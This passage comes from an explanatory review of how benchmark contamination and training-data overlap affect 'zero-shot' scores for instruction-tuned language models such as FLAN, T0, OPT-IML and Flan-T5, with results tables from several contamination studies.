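| OpenBookQA | 15% | 74.8% | about 73% |
| ARC-Easy | 20% | 79.0% | about 81% |
| ARC-Challenge | 16% | 64.2% | about 57% |

If FLAN had memorised the flagged questions, it should have scored higher on them. It did so only on ARC-Easy, by two or three points, which is within the sampling error for 477 flagged questions. Overlap with the pre-training data therefore probably had little effect on these three scores. PIQA's score looked more doubtful because both the goal and the solution matched pre-training text in 93 of its 1,838 questions, and Wei and colleagues marked it with an asterisk. The check did not cover the tuning data, so it cannot show how much FLAN gained on OpenBookQA from training on ARC.

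### T0 and the trouble with "commonsense"

Sanh and colleagues wanted one model that they could test on several new tasks. In *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, they sort 62 datasets into 12 tasks and hold out four of them:

- natural language inference
- coreference resolution, which includes working out what a pronoun refers to
- sentence completion
- word sense disambiguation, which means telling apart the senses of a word

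"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization", which introduced T0, held out natural language inference because people can do it without being taught. It also held out sentence completion because that task may be too similar to inference. To make the comparison with GPT-3 fair, it excluded all of GPT-3's evaluation datasets from the main T0 model's training data.

GPT-3's developers treat commonsense as a separate task, as do Wei and colleagues. Sanh and colleagues decided against this, noting that "commonsense" datasets range from innate knowledge and grade-school science to do-it-yourself instructions, American cultural norms and graduate-level theorems. They call GPT-3's definition of the category circular and doubt that scientific reasoning is commonsense. For example, they found most ARC questions difficult to answer themselves, even though the questions come from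 school exams. Inference and coreference datasets also require commonsense in practice, so a separate category would not include every dataset that requires it.

"Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization", the paper that introduced T0, groups question-answering datasets by format because it found no clear boundary between commonsense and reading comprehension. It concedes that grouping by content makes more sense in principle, since most people would regard a history exam and a physics exam as different tasks and would care less about whether either was multiple choice. ARC was still hard to place. The paper's appendix describes it as multiple-choice question answering, while its table of datasets lists it under closed-book question answering, meaning questions answered from memory.

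How datasets are grouped into task types can decide whether a score is zero-shot. The main T0 model trained on SciQ, QASC and other multiple-choice sets but not on OpenBookQA, so a T0 score on OpenBookQA would pass the unseen-dataset rule and fail the unseen-task-type rule. FLAN's OpenBookQA score passes the task-type rule under Wei and colleagues' clusters, but it would fail under the grouping in the T0 appendix because the FLAN model had trained on ARC, another multiple-choice set.

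The two teams also disagree about paraphrase detection. Wei and colleagues removed it from training before testing inference, but Sanh and colleagues kept it, arguing that a paraphrase must hold in both directions, whereas inference only has to hold in one. They also cite earlier work in which training a model on paraphrases beforehand made it worse at inference.

Sanh and colleagues trained T0+ and T0++ on datasets they had held out of T0's training, including HellaSwag. The median HellaSwag score across prompt templates rose from 33.7% for T0 to 85.8% for T0+. Exposure does not explain the whole increase, because T0's own score rose to 57.9% with no further training when they removed the instructions from its prompts. In their results table, they print scores that are not zero-shot in grey so that readers can tell which scores remain comparable.

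It is less clear how much a model gains from training on other datasets of the same type. None of the three models trained on StoryCloze, a sentence completion dataset like HellaSwag. The average score on StoryCloze rose from 92.4% for T0 to 96.4% for T0+, which had trained on HellaSwag. This is weak evidence that practice on a similar task helps, because the score on RTE, an inference dataset that neither model had trained on, fell by an unexplained 13 points between the same two models.

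The three rules also have to cover pre-training. Sanh and colleagues searched T0's pre-training text for the questions in their held-out tests and found matches for 912 of 10,000 HellaSwag questions. HellaSwag's correct endings come from the same web pages as its opening passages, so T0 may have been trained on some of the answers. Its HellaSwag score passes the strictest rule when only tuning data is counted, but may fail even the weakest rule for about 9% of the questions when pre-training data is counted too.

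### Several levels in one evaluation

Some developers report results under more than one rule. Iyer, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *OPT-IML*, tuned Meta's OPT models on about 1,500 tasks and tested them at three levels:

- tasks from categories that were entirely absent from tuning
- new tasks from categories that were partly present
- new questions from tasks that the model had trained on

The OPT-IML evaluation levels correspond to the unseen-task-type, unseen-dataset and unseen-question rules. Iyer and colleagues describe the last level as the standard setting for multi-task learning, so at that level "zero-shot" can only mean that the prompt contains no solved examples. Anyone quoting an OPT-IML score has to check which level the benchmark belongs to.

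Iyer and colleagues also improve on the usual unseen-dataset rule by comparing the original sources of the data instead of the dataset names. They do not allow a training task and an evaluation task to come from the same source. This catches cases that comparing names would miss, such as T0's training on CommonsenseQA through CoS-E.

To find shared sources, they compared every training task with every evaluation task and looked for examples that shared 13 consecutive words. When more than 1% of an evaluation set overlapped in this way, they examined the pair by hand, checking about 14,000 pairs in all. They removed one of the two tasks if learning the training task could give an unfair advantage on the evaluation task. A pair could stay if its tasks shared only a broad resource such as Wikipedia and had unrelated answers. They also deleted templates that changed a task into a different one,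 such as writing a question instead of answering it, because those templates make it unclear which category a task belongs to.

A search for 13 shared words in a row can miss short questions. "What could water turn into?" and its five options total only twelve words, so two datasets could both contain them without a match if their templates put different words around them.

Longpre and colleagues report three groups of tests for Flan 2022, called held-in, chain-of-thought and held-out:

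| Group | Tests | What the name reveals about training |
|---|---|---|
| Held-in | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, middle-school science exams, BoolQ (yes-or-no questions about a passage) and four inference sets | the model trained on these datasets |
| Chain-of-thought | CommonsenseQA and four other reasoning sets, mostly arithmetic | nothing: the name describes the form of the answer |
| Held-out | MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult tasks | the developers kept these benchmarks out of training |

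The mixture includes CommonsenseQA questions through CoS-E, so that test is not new to the model. Readers could easily assume that it and the other chain-of-thought tests are new, because none of them is in the held-in group.

The held-out label also needs care. Longpre and colleagues removed MMLU tasks from the Super-NaturalInstructions part of the Flan 2022 mixture, but the mixture still contains ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, which are probably the sources of much of MMLU's auxiliary training set. If so, the MMLU score meets the unseen-question rule even though the model has trained on much of MMLU's own training material.

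A held-in score is a poor guide to how a model will do on a task it wasn't trained on, because held-in and held-out scores can respond very differently to the same change. Longpre and colleagues varied the number of tasks in the mixture and always included the held-in ones. Held-in scores peaked at around 200 tasks and then declined, while scores on MMLU, which was held out, kept rising for most model sizes up to the full 1,836 tasks. In another experiment, they left out the templates they had added to reverse a task, for instance by asking for the question that fits an answer. The held-in average stayed at 73.8%, but the MMLU score fell from 50.3% to 41.7%.

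### How the label goes wrong

A "zero-shot" label can mislead readers even if every team involved has been careful. FLAN's 2021 score on OpenBookQA comes from a model that had not trained on the benchmark, but the Flan 2022 collection, which was used to train Flan-T5, includes it. Suppose a developer now tests Flan-T5 on OpenBookQA without solved examples in the prompt and reports the result as zero-shot. The label correctly describes the prompt, but a reader who remembers the 2021 paper may think that the benchmark was new to the model.

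A score can also become misleading when it is copied from one table to another. Longpre and colleagues report that the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 averages 73.8% on held-in tests with zero-shot prompts and 74.8% with few-shot prompts. The "Held-In" heading in their table shows that the model was trained on these datasets, which include ARC. If someone copies the 73.8% into a column headed "zero-shot" without the "Held-In" heading, it looks like evidence that the model generalises to new tasks.

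A score can also be mislabeled as zero-shot when the prompt contains solved examples. Wei and colleagues learned through correspondence with GPT-3's developers that the model's "zero-shot" prompts for two reading comprehension sets, DROP and SQuADv2, included other questions about the same passage with their answers. Wei and colleagues marked those scores as not directly comparable with their own.

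Sanh and colleagues had a similar problem with LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. GPT-3 was trained on the book collection that all of LAMBADA's passages came from, and its developers estimated that 57% of the test examples were in its training data. This was part of the reason Sanh and colleagues left LAMBADA out of their comparison.

### T0 and UnifiedQA in a later paper

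Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, had to deal with overlap in models that other teams had trained. Their method finds a model's answers to yes-or-no questions in its internal activations, without using any correct answers. They tested it against the zero-shot answers of six models, including T0 and UnifiedQA, on ten datasets, including PIQA and BoolQ. Inflated zero-shot scores would make the method look worse by comparison.

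The paper states that T0 had trained on nine of the ten datasets, describes its zero-shot accuracy as inflated, and leaves it out of the averages. The scores support this description. T0's zero-shot accuracy was 90.5%, the same as that of a classifier trained on the correct answers, which the paper treats as a ceiling. Zero-shot accuracy for T5, the model family T0 was built from, was 26 points below the ceiling.

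Leaving out T0 raised the main result, the new method's average advantage over zero-shot answers, from 1.2 points across six models to 4.0 points across five. The exclusion is justified, but the abstract wrongly describes the 4-point advantage as an average "across 6 models".

The figure of nine datasets is hard to reconcile with the T0 paper. Sanh and colleagues list four of the ten as training data for T0, five for T0+ and seven for T0++. If Burns and colleagues used the original T0, they could have kept its results on the other six datasets. Four of those six, two on inference and two on sentence completion, belong to task types that T0's developers held out of training.

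Burns and colleagues also report that T0 had trained on some of the data in their test splits. Sanh and colleagues trained T0 only on official training splits, so Burns and colleagues probably drew some of their examples from those splits before dividing them into new training and test sets. When an evaluator re-splits a benchmark, questions the model trained on can end up in the new test set.

UnifiedQA stayed in the averages, and the note under the results table mentions only T0. UnifiedQA appears to have been trained on BoolQ, which would make its BoolQ score supervised. The effect on the main result is small. Even if training had raised that score by 20 points, the five-model average would have risen by only 0.4 points. Removing UnifiedQA would increase the new method's advantage from 4.0 to 4.6 points. The omission matters more to anyone quoting UnifiedQA's 80.4% as a zero-shot score.

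Two other models in the comparison, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, needed extra training before they could give zero-shot answers. Burns and colleagues trained them on MNLI, a natural language inference dataset, and say they did not use it for evaluation, which satisfies the unseen-dataset rule. But two of the ten test datasets are also inference datasets, so the scores on those two would fail the task-type rule that Wei and colleagues used.

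### Which claims remain possible

The table below applies the three rules to scores from prompts without solved examples. Anyone who claims that a score is for a new task type should state which task grouping they used, because the same score can support that claim under one grouping but not another.

| What the model trained on | New questions | New dataset | New task type | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
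| Nothing from the benchmark or its task type | yes | yes | yes | FLAN on OpenBookQA, under Wei and colleagues' clusters |
| Other datasets of the same form (format exposure) | yes | yes | no, if the grouping is by form | T0 on OpenBookQA |
| The benchmark's training questions (training-split exposure) | yes | no | no | Flan-T5 on ARC |
| The same training questions under another name | yes | no | no | T0 on CommonsenseQA, through CoS-E |
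| The questions used for scoring, with or without answers (test-question leakage) | no | no | no | a model trained on CoS-E's validation split and scored on CommonsenseQA's |
| An unpublished mixture | unknown | unknown | unknown | Qwen models on any of these benchmarks |

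## How much training on a benchmark's own training questions raises its score

Isolating how much a benchmark's training questions raise a model's score requires two copies of the model, tuned on mixtures that differ in only one respect. One mixture contains the benchmark's training split, and the other replaces it with the same number of multiple-choice questions from unrelated sources. Most of the available experiments change several things at once.

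### What the training questions can teach

A model can learn the answer format from any multiple-choice set. OLMo-7B scored far lower on OpenBookQA with the options listed than with cloze scoring. Training on SciQ's questions would probably have taught it to reply with the right letter just as well as training on OpenBookQA's own.

A model can also learn habits specific to a benchmark's question writers. Mihaylov and colleagues trained several simple networks on OpenBookQA without any science facts. The network that was not given the question scored 49.6% on the test questions, almost 25 points above chance. The one designed to pick the odd option out scored 50.2%. A third network, which compared each option with the question, also scored 50.2%, so having the question helped it very little. These figures come from the paper's results table and are slightly higher than the 48% in its introduction.

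Mihaylov and colleagues suggest that this works because options such as "flying cats" are hardly ever the answer to a science question, and because workers tended to write the right answer first and then three wrong ones that resembled each other. Simpler tricks, such as always picking the longest option or always picking A, would have failed. The longest option is right in only 18.6% of the questions, and the researchers shuffled the options after finding that A was the answer to 69% of the questions.

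A large language model would gain much less than 25 points from these habits. They help only when it would otherwise have to guess, and it can already answer many of the questions whose answers they reveal.

CommonsenseQA depends on even fewer writers. Talmor and colleagues report that 122 workers wrote its questions and that ten of them wrote more than 85%. The official split is random, so these ten people wrote most of both the training questions and the questions used for scoring. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (2019), by Geva and colleagues, used CommonsenseQA's records of who wrote each question to study this problem. *Cascading Biases* (2022) summarises the finding that models generalise poorly to crowdsourced questions when different people wrote the training and test questions, which suggests that models learn the habits of particular writers.

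### Facts and concepts shared between splits

Each of OpenBookQA's 5,957 questions starts from one of 1,326 science facts, so an average fact has four or five questions. Mihaylov and colleagues do not report how many facts appear in both the training and test splits, but a rough estimate is possible. Workers received their facts at random. If the split is random too, the probability that a test question shares its fact with at least one of the 4,957 training questions is

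$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{1326}\right)^{4957} \approx 0.98$$

Nearly every test question would then share a fact with a training question. If the dataset's creators used different facts for the two splits, the true figure would be zero. The released training and validation questions come with their facts, so anyone can count the overlap for the validation split instead of estimating it.

Sharing a fact probably helps less than the 98% suggests. When Mihaylov and colleagues gave a network the exact fact behind each test question, it scored 55.8%, about five points more than the networks without facts. It reached 76.9% only when they also supplied the second piece of knowledge that the question's writer had in mind. Training on other questions about heat conduction helps a model less than giving it the fact. A modern language model has also learned that metal conducts heat before it is trained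 on any of OpenBookQA.

Repetition matters more in benchmarks that ask for plain facts. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) cites counts showing that 58% to 72% of test answers in Natural Questions, TriviaQA and WebQuestions also occur in their training sets, and that 28% to 34% of test questions overlap with training questions. A model can do well on these tests by memorising training answers.

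In CommonsenseQA, sharing concepts between training and test questions seems to have made the test harder. The 12,247 original questions cover only 2,254 source concepts, so with a random split most test questions share a concept with some training question. BERT-large and other models did worse on this split than on the one that kept the concepts apart. GPT, an early OpenAI model, scored 45.5% on the random split and 55.5% on the other, and Talmor and colleagues report an average loss of five points for trained models.

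They also tested four models that had not trained on CommonsenseQA. Each model's scores on the two splits differed by at most 1.5 points, so the two test sets are about equally hard, and the gap comes from what the other models learned in training. This fits the researchers' suspicion that memorised answers led the networks to wrong ones. Removing training questions because they share a concept with the test may therefore not lower the score. Larger models may not be affected in this way, however. Both splits also involve training on CommonsenseQA, so the comparison does not show how much that training raises scores overall.

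### Training on the questions deliberately

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Don't Make Your LLM an Evaluation Benchmark Cheater*, measured the effect directly. They took four open models with between 1.3 and 7 billion parameters and continued training them on benchmark data under four conditions:

- MMLU's auxiliary training set, which already contains questions from ARC and OpenBookQA
- that set and the training splits of all the other benchmarks in the study
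- the same training splits with the prompts used at test time, including the task description and any solved examples
- all of this and the test questions themselves

They call the last condition the most extreme case and report it only for reference. The scores for the benchmarks that matter most here, in percent, were:

| Benchmark | Model | No extra training | MMLU set | All training splits | With test prompts | With test questions |
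|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 21.4 | 20.4 | 29.4 | 31.8 | 63.2 |
| | phi-1.5 1.3B | 38.4 | 40.0 | 42.4 | 39.8 | 94.2 |
| | OpenLLaMA 3B | 26.6 | 32.0 | 42.0 | 40.8 | 96.2 |
| | LLaMA-2 7B | 32.2 | 36.8 | 48.0 | 45.0 | 99.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 23.3 | 27.4 | 33.4 | 34.1 | 70.3 |
| | phi-1.5 1.3B | 45.0 | 48.6 | 47.9 | 47.2 | 92.9 |
| | OpenLLaMA 3B | 33.9 | 35.4 | 41.6 | 41.6 | 97.9 |
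| | LLaMA-2 7B | 41.3 | 36.5 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 99.2 |
| ARC-Easy | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 56.0 | 50.9 | 63.7 | 64.4 | 88.2 |
| | phi-1.5 1.3B | 75.8 | 75.9 | 75.0 | 75.0 | 97.5 |
| | OpenLLaMA 3B | 69.6 | 58.9 | 72.3 | 71.8 | 99.2 |
| | LLaMA-2 7B | 72.5 | 61.9 | 76.6 | 76.6 | 99.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | GPT-Neo 1.3B | 18.4 | 20.4 | 18.3 | 30.5 | 32.0 |
| | phi-1.5 1.3B | 41.9 | 37.9 | 18.7 | 33.6 | 34.2 |
| | OpenLLaMA 3B | 23.8 | 48.0 | 61.0 | 68.5 | 94.2 |
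| | LLaMA-2 7B | 55.7 | 57.3 | 69.6 | 77.2 | 99.3 |

Training on all the training splits raised OpenBookQA scores by 4 to 16 points, and by 11 on average. The average gain was 7 points on ARC-Challenge and 3 on ARC-Easy. These gains are large enough to change how models rank. LLaMA-65B scored 38.4% on OpenBookQA without the extra training, and LLaMA-2 7B, about one-ninth its size, scored almost ten points higher with it. Training on leaked test questions raised OpenBookQA scores much more, by an average of 59 points.

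The MMLU training set includes training questions from OpenBookQA and ARC, yet training on it raised LLaMA-2's OpenBookQA score by less than five points and lowered its ARC-Easy score by almost eleven. When Zhou and colleagues added the other training splits, the model's OpenBookQA score rose by another eleven points, even though the MMLU set already contained OpenBookQA questions. The wording of the questions, or how often they appeared, must have mattered, as well as their content.

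A mismatch in format may explain this. The starting scores look like raw cloze scores, because LLaMA-65B's 38.4% on OpenBookQA is close to the 37.0% that Llama 3 8B got when Gu and colleagues scored it that way. MMLU questions, however, normally come with lettered options. If the models were trained on OpenBookQA in one format and tested in the other, much of what they learned may not have carried over. Training on a benchmark's training split might then noticeably raise a model's score under one scoring method but have almost no visible effect under the other.

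CommonsenseQA gives a cleaner estimate, because its questions are not known to be in the MMLU set. Between the second and third columns, OpenLLaMA gained 13 points and LLaMA-2 gained 12. OpenLLaMA had already gained 24 points from the MMLU set alone, probably because it had learned to deal with multiple-choice questions. The 12- and 13-point gains cannot all be credited to CommonsenseQA's training questions. Zhou and colleagues added the training splits of two mathematics benchmarks in the same step, and they tested CommonsenseQA with prompts that ask for a written explanation before the answer, so practice at worked solutions could also have helped.

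After training on all the training splits, the two smallest models scored near or below chance on CommonsenseQA, and phi-1.5 fell from 41.9% to 18.7%. Adding the test prompts to the training data raised all four models' scores by between 7 and 15 points. The same addition lowered three of the four scores on OpenBookQA, where the prompts contain no solved examples, but by no more than three points. The OpenBookQA results support Zhou and colleagues' conclusion that scores keep rising as the leak gets worse, but only once the test questions themselves are in the training data.

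The best evidence on format comes from C3, a Chinese multiple-choice reading test. Zhou and colleagues point out that training on the benchmarks doubled the models' scores, even though the models had seen very little Chinese. Most of that gain came from the MMLU set, which is in English. Training on it raised LLaMA-2 from 37.7% to 78.1%, and adding all the other training questions, including C3's own, raised the score only to 78.3%. For the other three models, the MMLU set accounted for between 63% and 84% of the gain. Someone who compared only the first and last scores would credit C3's training questions with a gain that the models had mostly made without them.

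### The cost on other tasks

Training only on benchmark questions can make a model worse at other tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested three models on LAMBADA (predicting the last word of a passage), XSum (summarising an article) and HumanEval (writing short programs), before and after training on all the benchmarks' training splits. LLaMA-2 fell from 68.2 to 61.0 on LAMBADA, from 8.67 to 0.25 on XSum and from 26.8 to 8.5 on HumanEval. GPT-Neo hardly changed on LAMBADA and improved slightly on HumanEval.

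Some of this damage was to the style of the models' answers. After training on the MMLU set alone, LLaMA-2's score on CoQA, which requires answers in the model's own words, dropped from 25.9% to zero, as would happen if the model had learned to answer everything with a letter. When the researchers then tuned the models on general instruction data, LLaMA-2's XSum score recovered to 8.55, almost the same as the 8.64 of a copy that had never trained on the benchmarks. Its HumanEval score reached only 20.7, compared with 28.7 for the other copy.

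Zhou and colleagues did not mix the benchmark questions with other data, which they say would have taken more computing power than they had. Real instruction-tuning mixtures are much less concentrated. In FLAN's mixture, OpenBookQA is one of 62 datasets. The gains and side effects that Zhou and colleagues found are therefore probably larger than those from a normal mixture. Good results on other tasks also aren't a sign that a model had no exposure to benchmark questions, since a varied mixture would protect those results.

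### What the Flan 2022 experiments add

Longpre and colleagues tested a realistic mixture, Flan 2022, by removing parts of it and retraining the 3-billion-parameter version of Flan-T5 each time. Without the chain-of-thought data, the model's zero-shot average on five reasoning sets, including CommonsenseQA, fell from 35.8% to 28.8%.

The experiment does not isolate how much of the seven points came from training on those benchmarks. CommonsenseQA is only one of the five sets, and its questions stayed in the mixture through CoS-E. Removing the data also removed training in writing explanations, which all five tests call for. In the same experiment, the score fell by eight points on BIG-Bench Hard, which Longpre and colleagues had kept out of training. A general loss of training in reasoning could explain both declines.

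In another experiment, they gave every source in the collection equal weight and then left out one source at a time. These are some of the results, in percent:

| Mixture | Held-in tests | Chain-of-thought tests | MMLU (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sources | 64.9 | 41.4 | 47.3 |
| Without FLAN 2021 | 55.3 | 38.6 | 45.7 |
| Without the rest of P3 | 63.2 | 43.4 | 44.7 |
| Without chain-of-thought data | 65.6 | 29.1 | 46.8 |

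Leaving out FLAN 2021 lowered the held-in average, which includes both parts of ARC, by almost ten points and the MMLU score by less than two. One would expect this if training on a benchmark's own questions mattered more than general practice. But the researchers removed dozens of datasets at once, and other sources may still have contained some of the same questions.

"The rest of P3" means the datasets in P3 that FLAN 2021 lacks, which should include CoS-E. Without them, the average on the five chain-of-thought tests rose by two points. This is weak evidence about CommonsenseQA, because a ten-point loss on one test would lower the average by only two points, and gains on the other four could easily offset that.

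The experiment in which held-in scores peaked at about 200 tasks does not isolate the effect of exposure either, because every version of the mixture, from eight tasks to the full collection, contained the held-in tasks. Scores may have declined after the peak because each held-in dataset got a smaller share of the training as others were added. Larger models peaked later and lost less, which fits that explanation.

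Comparing T0 with T0+ comes closer to a clean test, but even there the mixtures differ by several benchmarks at once.

### Giving every model the same training

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, gave all the models the same extra training, rather than finding out what each had already trained on, and then looked at how much the models still differed. They use "training on the test task" to mean any use of knowledge about a test during training, including adding instruction data to pre-training and choosing pre-training data by its effect on benchmark scores.

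They collected 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, and divided them into those trained before and after November 2023. Around that time, developers' reports began to mention instruction data in pre-training. For each benchmark, they then fitted the equation

$$A = \alpha \max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r + \epsilon$$

Here *A* is a model's accuracy and *C* is its pre-training computation, which they estimated as six times its parameter count times its number of training tokens (words or pieces of words). The model scores at chance level, *r*, until log *C* reaches the threshold *c*ₑ, and above that its accuracy rises at the rate *α*. *N* is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and *ε* is random noise. The important term is *θ*, the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same pre-training computation.

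Newer models outscored older ones by 7 points on MMLU and by 19 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same data, using MMLU's auxiliary training set of about 100,000 questions for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems from two other collections for GSM8K. Afterwards, the gap was half a point on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant. The older models had improved a great deal and the newer ones only a little, as if the newer ones had already trained on similar data.

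The researchers checked this by creating the advantage themselves. They fine-tuned a copy of each of the larger old models on the same data, and the copies scored 9 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22 points higher on GSM8K. When they then fine-tuned both groups, the lead disappeared. Surprisingly little data changed what the models appeared able to do. Older models began to beat chance on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10²² operations of pre-training. Training on 6,400 practice questions cut that threshold by more than half, and training on 64,000 cut it to less than a twentieth.

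ARC and HellaSwag show which part of the training mattered. These are the average gaps between newer and older models with the same pre-training compute, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Cloze scoring | Options listed | Options listed, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 | 12.0 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 | 11.4 | 0.9 |
| MMLU | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.5 |

Only the gaps in the middle column, where the newer models lead, are statistically significant. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that newer models are better at answering multiple-choice questions and do not necessarily know more. They think memorisation of test questions is an unlikely explanation, because a model that had memorised the answers should also do better with cloze scoring.

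That reasoning is a strong argument against test-question leakage but a weaker one against training-split exposure. In Zhou and colleagues' MMLU condition, LLaMA-2 trained on ARC's training questions, and its ARC scores fell. If those were cloze scores, as they appear to be, newer models could have trained on ARC's training split without showing any lead under cloze scoring. The averages could also hide individual models' results. For example, the newer group includes OLMo-7B-0424, whose CommonsenseQA score jumped only when the options were listed.

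Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues also infer that the extra training only has to resemble the task, not the test questions, because training on the MMLU set closed the gap on both ARC and HellaSwag. The ARC result is doubtful evidence for this, since the MMLU set contains ARC's own training questions. The HellaSwag result is better evidence because HellaSwag is not known to be among the set's sources.

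### How far the adjustment can be trusted

The disappearance of the lead proves what caused it only if fine-tuning a finished model has much the same effect as including similar data in pre-training, and if the extra training is enough to bring every model to the point where more would not help. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues state both assumptions and offer some support for them. A classifier given only a model's compute and GSM8K score could distinguish older from newer models 74% of the time. After the older models were fine-tuned, its accuracy was 53%, close to chance.

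The researchers estimated that close to none of the lead on either MMLU or GSM8K came from anything other than training on the task. The estimate is less precise for GSM8K, with a standard error of 3.2 points compared with 0.9 for MMLU, so a real improvement of several points in mathematics could have gone unnoticed.

The method also worked less well when the practice questions were a poor match for the test. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question, fine-tuning only reduced the lead of newer models from 3.6 to 2.4 points. Nearly all the practice questions had four options, and when the researchers cut the test to four options too, the remaining lead was 1.6 points and not statistically significant. Results for 36 instruction-tuned and chat models resembled those for the base models. Newer models led by 6 points on MMLU and 15 on GSM8K, and fine-tuning removed most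 of both leads.

The adjustment changed a model's MMLU ranking by 4.8 places on average, and by 16 places for one model. Before the adjustment, Alibaba's Qwen 1.5 models looked clearly better than Meta's Llama 2 and the older Pythia models, which did no better than chance. Afterwards, the three families performed about equally for the same pre-training compute.

Repeating this requires access to the models' weights, considerable computing power and suitable training data, which not every benchmark has. Fine-tuning all the models took about 10,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) proposes a version that needs only one example from the benchmark for its first step, followed by reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. This version made the models' rankings on GSM8K and MathQA, another mathematics benchmark,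 more similar. Because the models are trained on the same questions that determine their scores, the researchers also checked the method for overfitting on separate test questions.

### Whether such training is a fault

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues see nothing wrong with training on the test task, which means preparing a model for the kind of test it will take, though they agree that test questions should never be in the training data. They also doubt that anyone could stop developers from training this way. They compare it to altitude training, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organisers did not ban it, and athletes everywhere took it up.

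Zhou and colleagues count training on a benchmark's training split as leakage. They object that "zero-shot" and "few-shot" scores should measure how a model handles something new, and that this training makes the test much easier because the material is familiar. It also makes comparisons unfair, since readers rarely know which models were trained this way. Zhou and colleagues advise developers to leave the training splits of major benchmarks out of pre-training data if possible, and to report any overlap that remains.

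Someone choosing a model to fine-tune for their own science questions is better off comparing candidates after equal training, because the original scores partly reflect which models had already been trained on the task. But scores after equal training can't show that a model could answer OpenBookQA without learning the task, because by then every model has been trained on it.

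## How much leaked test questions raise a score, and whether the effect lasts

The 59-point gain that Zhou and colleagues produced by training on OpenBookQA's test questions is close to a worst case, because the model saw the leaked questions last, with little other data mixed in. Accidental leaks usually make up a smaller share of the training data, and many happen early in pre-training, before most of the other text. Their effect depends on how many copies of a question the model trains on, how large the model is, and how much new data follows.

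Most direct evidence on commonsense and school science questions comes from studies of pre-training. Experiments on later training stages have mostly used mathematics, programming and logic puzzles, so their results apply to CommonsenseQA or ARC only by analogy.

### Repeated questions in pre-training

Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, trained small language models from scratch and mixed benchmark questions into the training text. The questions came from ARC-Easy, Social IQa, PIQA, HellaSwag, MMLU, BoolQ and WinoGrande, a fill-in-the-blank test of commonsense. Each inserted text was a question with its right answer, worded exactly as in the later evaluation. Some questions appeared 4 times in the training data, others 12, 32 or 144 times, and 10,000 did not appear at all. (The paper's description of the method says 36 where its results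 say 32.)

The researchers then used cloze scoring to compare accuracy on the inserted questions with accuracy on the 10,000 held-out ones. These are the results in percent, averaged over the mix of benchmarks:

| Model size (parameters) | Held out | 4 copies | 12 copies | 32 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 42.2 | 48.1 | 56.9 | 80.7 | 96.5 |
| 350 million | 44.7 | 55.7 | 69.9 | 89.2 | 95.5 |
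| 774 million | 49.2 | 64.8 | 81.3 | 93.0 | 96.1 |
| 1.6 billion | 52.1 | 67.6 | 82.3 | 91.9 | 95.4 |

Four copies of the test questions raised accuracy by 6 to 16 points, and twelve copies raised it by 15 to 32. This takes very little text, since one copy of 10,000 questions would make up about 0.003% of the 774-million-parameter model's training data. Bordt and colleagues estimate that a single copy could add as much as 3 points, though in preliminary experiments they often found a gain of only one or two, which is within their margin of error. ARC-Easy supplied only 6% of the questions and Social IQa 8%, so the gain on either benchmark could differ from these averages.

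The models in the table trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio recommended by the developers of Chinchilla, a 2022 language model. When every model trained on the same 7 billion tokens instead, larger models gained more from the same leak. Four copies of the test questions raised the smallest model's score by 5 points and the largest model's by 20.

Scores on the held-out questions also show whether training on part of a benchmark helps with the rest. One model had memorised its inserted questions and got more than 97% of them right, but it scored 42.2% on the held-out questions, against 41.9% for a model with no inserted questions. In this small model, the gain came from training on the same questions, not from learning their style. Zhou and colleagues found gains from training splits alone, but most of their models were larger and trained on the questions last.

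Bordt and colleagues first removed near-duplicates because all seven benchmarks contain questions that reveal the answers to others. For example, an ARC-Easy question about a toy boat and an MMLU question both ask what a wave transfers, and the answer to both is "energy". Training on an ordinary training split, with near-duplicates left in, might raise scores more.

Natural leaks seem to fall at the low end of the table's range. Bordt and colleagues looked for 44,000 benchmark questions in FineWeb-Edu, the 100-billion-token collection of web pages that was their source of training text. They found little overlap with HellaSwag, PIQA, Social IQa or WinoGrande. Some questions from ARC-Easy, MMLU and BoolQ had close matches, usually fewer than ten each. One ARC-Easy question, about the best material for insulating an icehouse, appears with all four options, followed by another exam question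 instead of the answer. Such a copy probably helps a model less than the inserted texts did, since those included the right answer.

Other researchers can study the same effect with *Hubble* (2025), a set of models trained in pairs. According to *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026), both models in a pair had the same training, except that one also trained on test questions from WinoGrande, MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and the factual question set PopQA.

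### How the effect fades

Training on more new text weakens the effect and can remove it. Twelve copies of the leaked questions, spread throughout training, gave the 124-million-parameter model an 18-point advantage at about 40 tokens per parameter. At about 300 tokens per parameter, the advantage was too small to measure. Many real models train on comparable amounts of text for their size, such as OLMo-7B at about 350 tokens per parameter and Llama 3 70B at more than 200.

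In another experiment, Bordt and colleagues put all the copies into one early stretch of training and continued with clean text. After a further 2.5 billion tokens, the model still did better on the inserted questions at every level of repetition. After about 12 billion, the advantage was gone, even for questions that had appeared 144 times.

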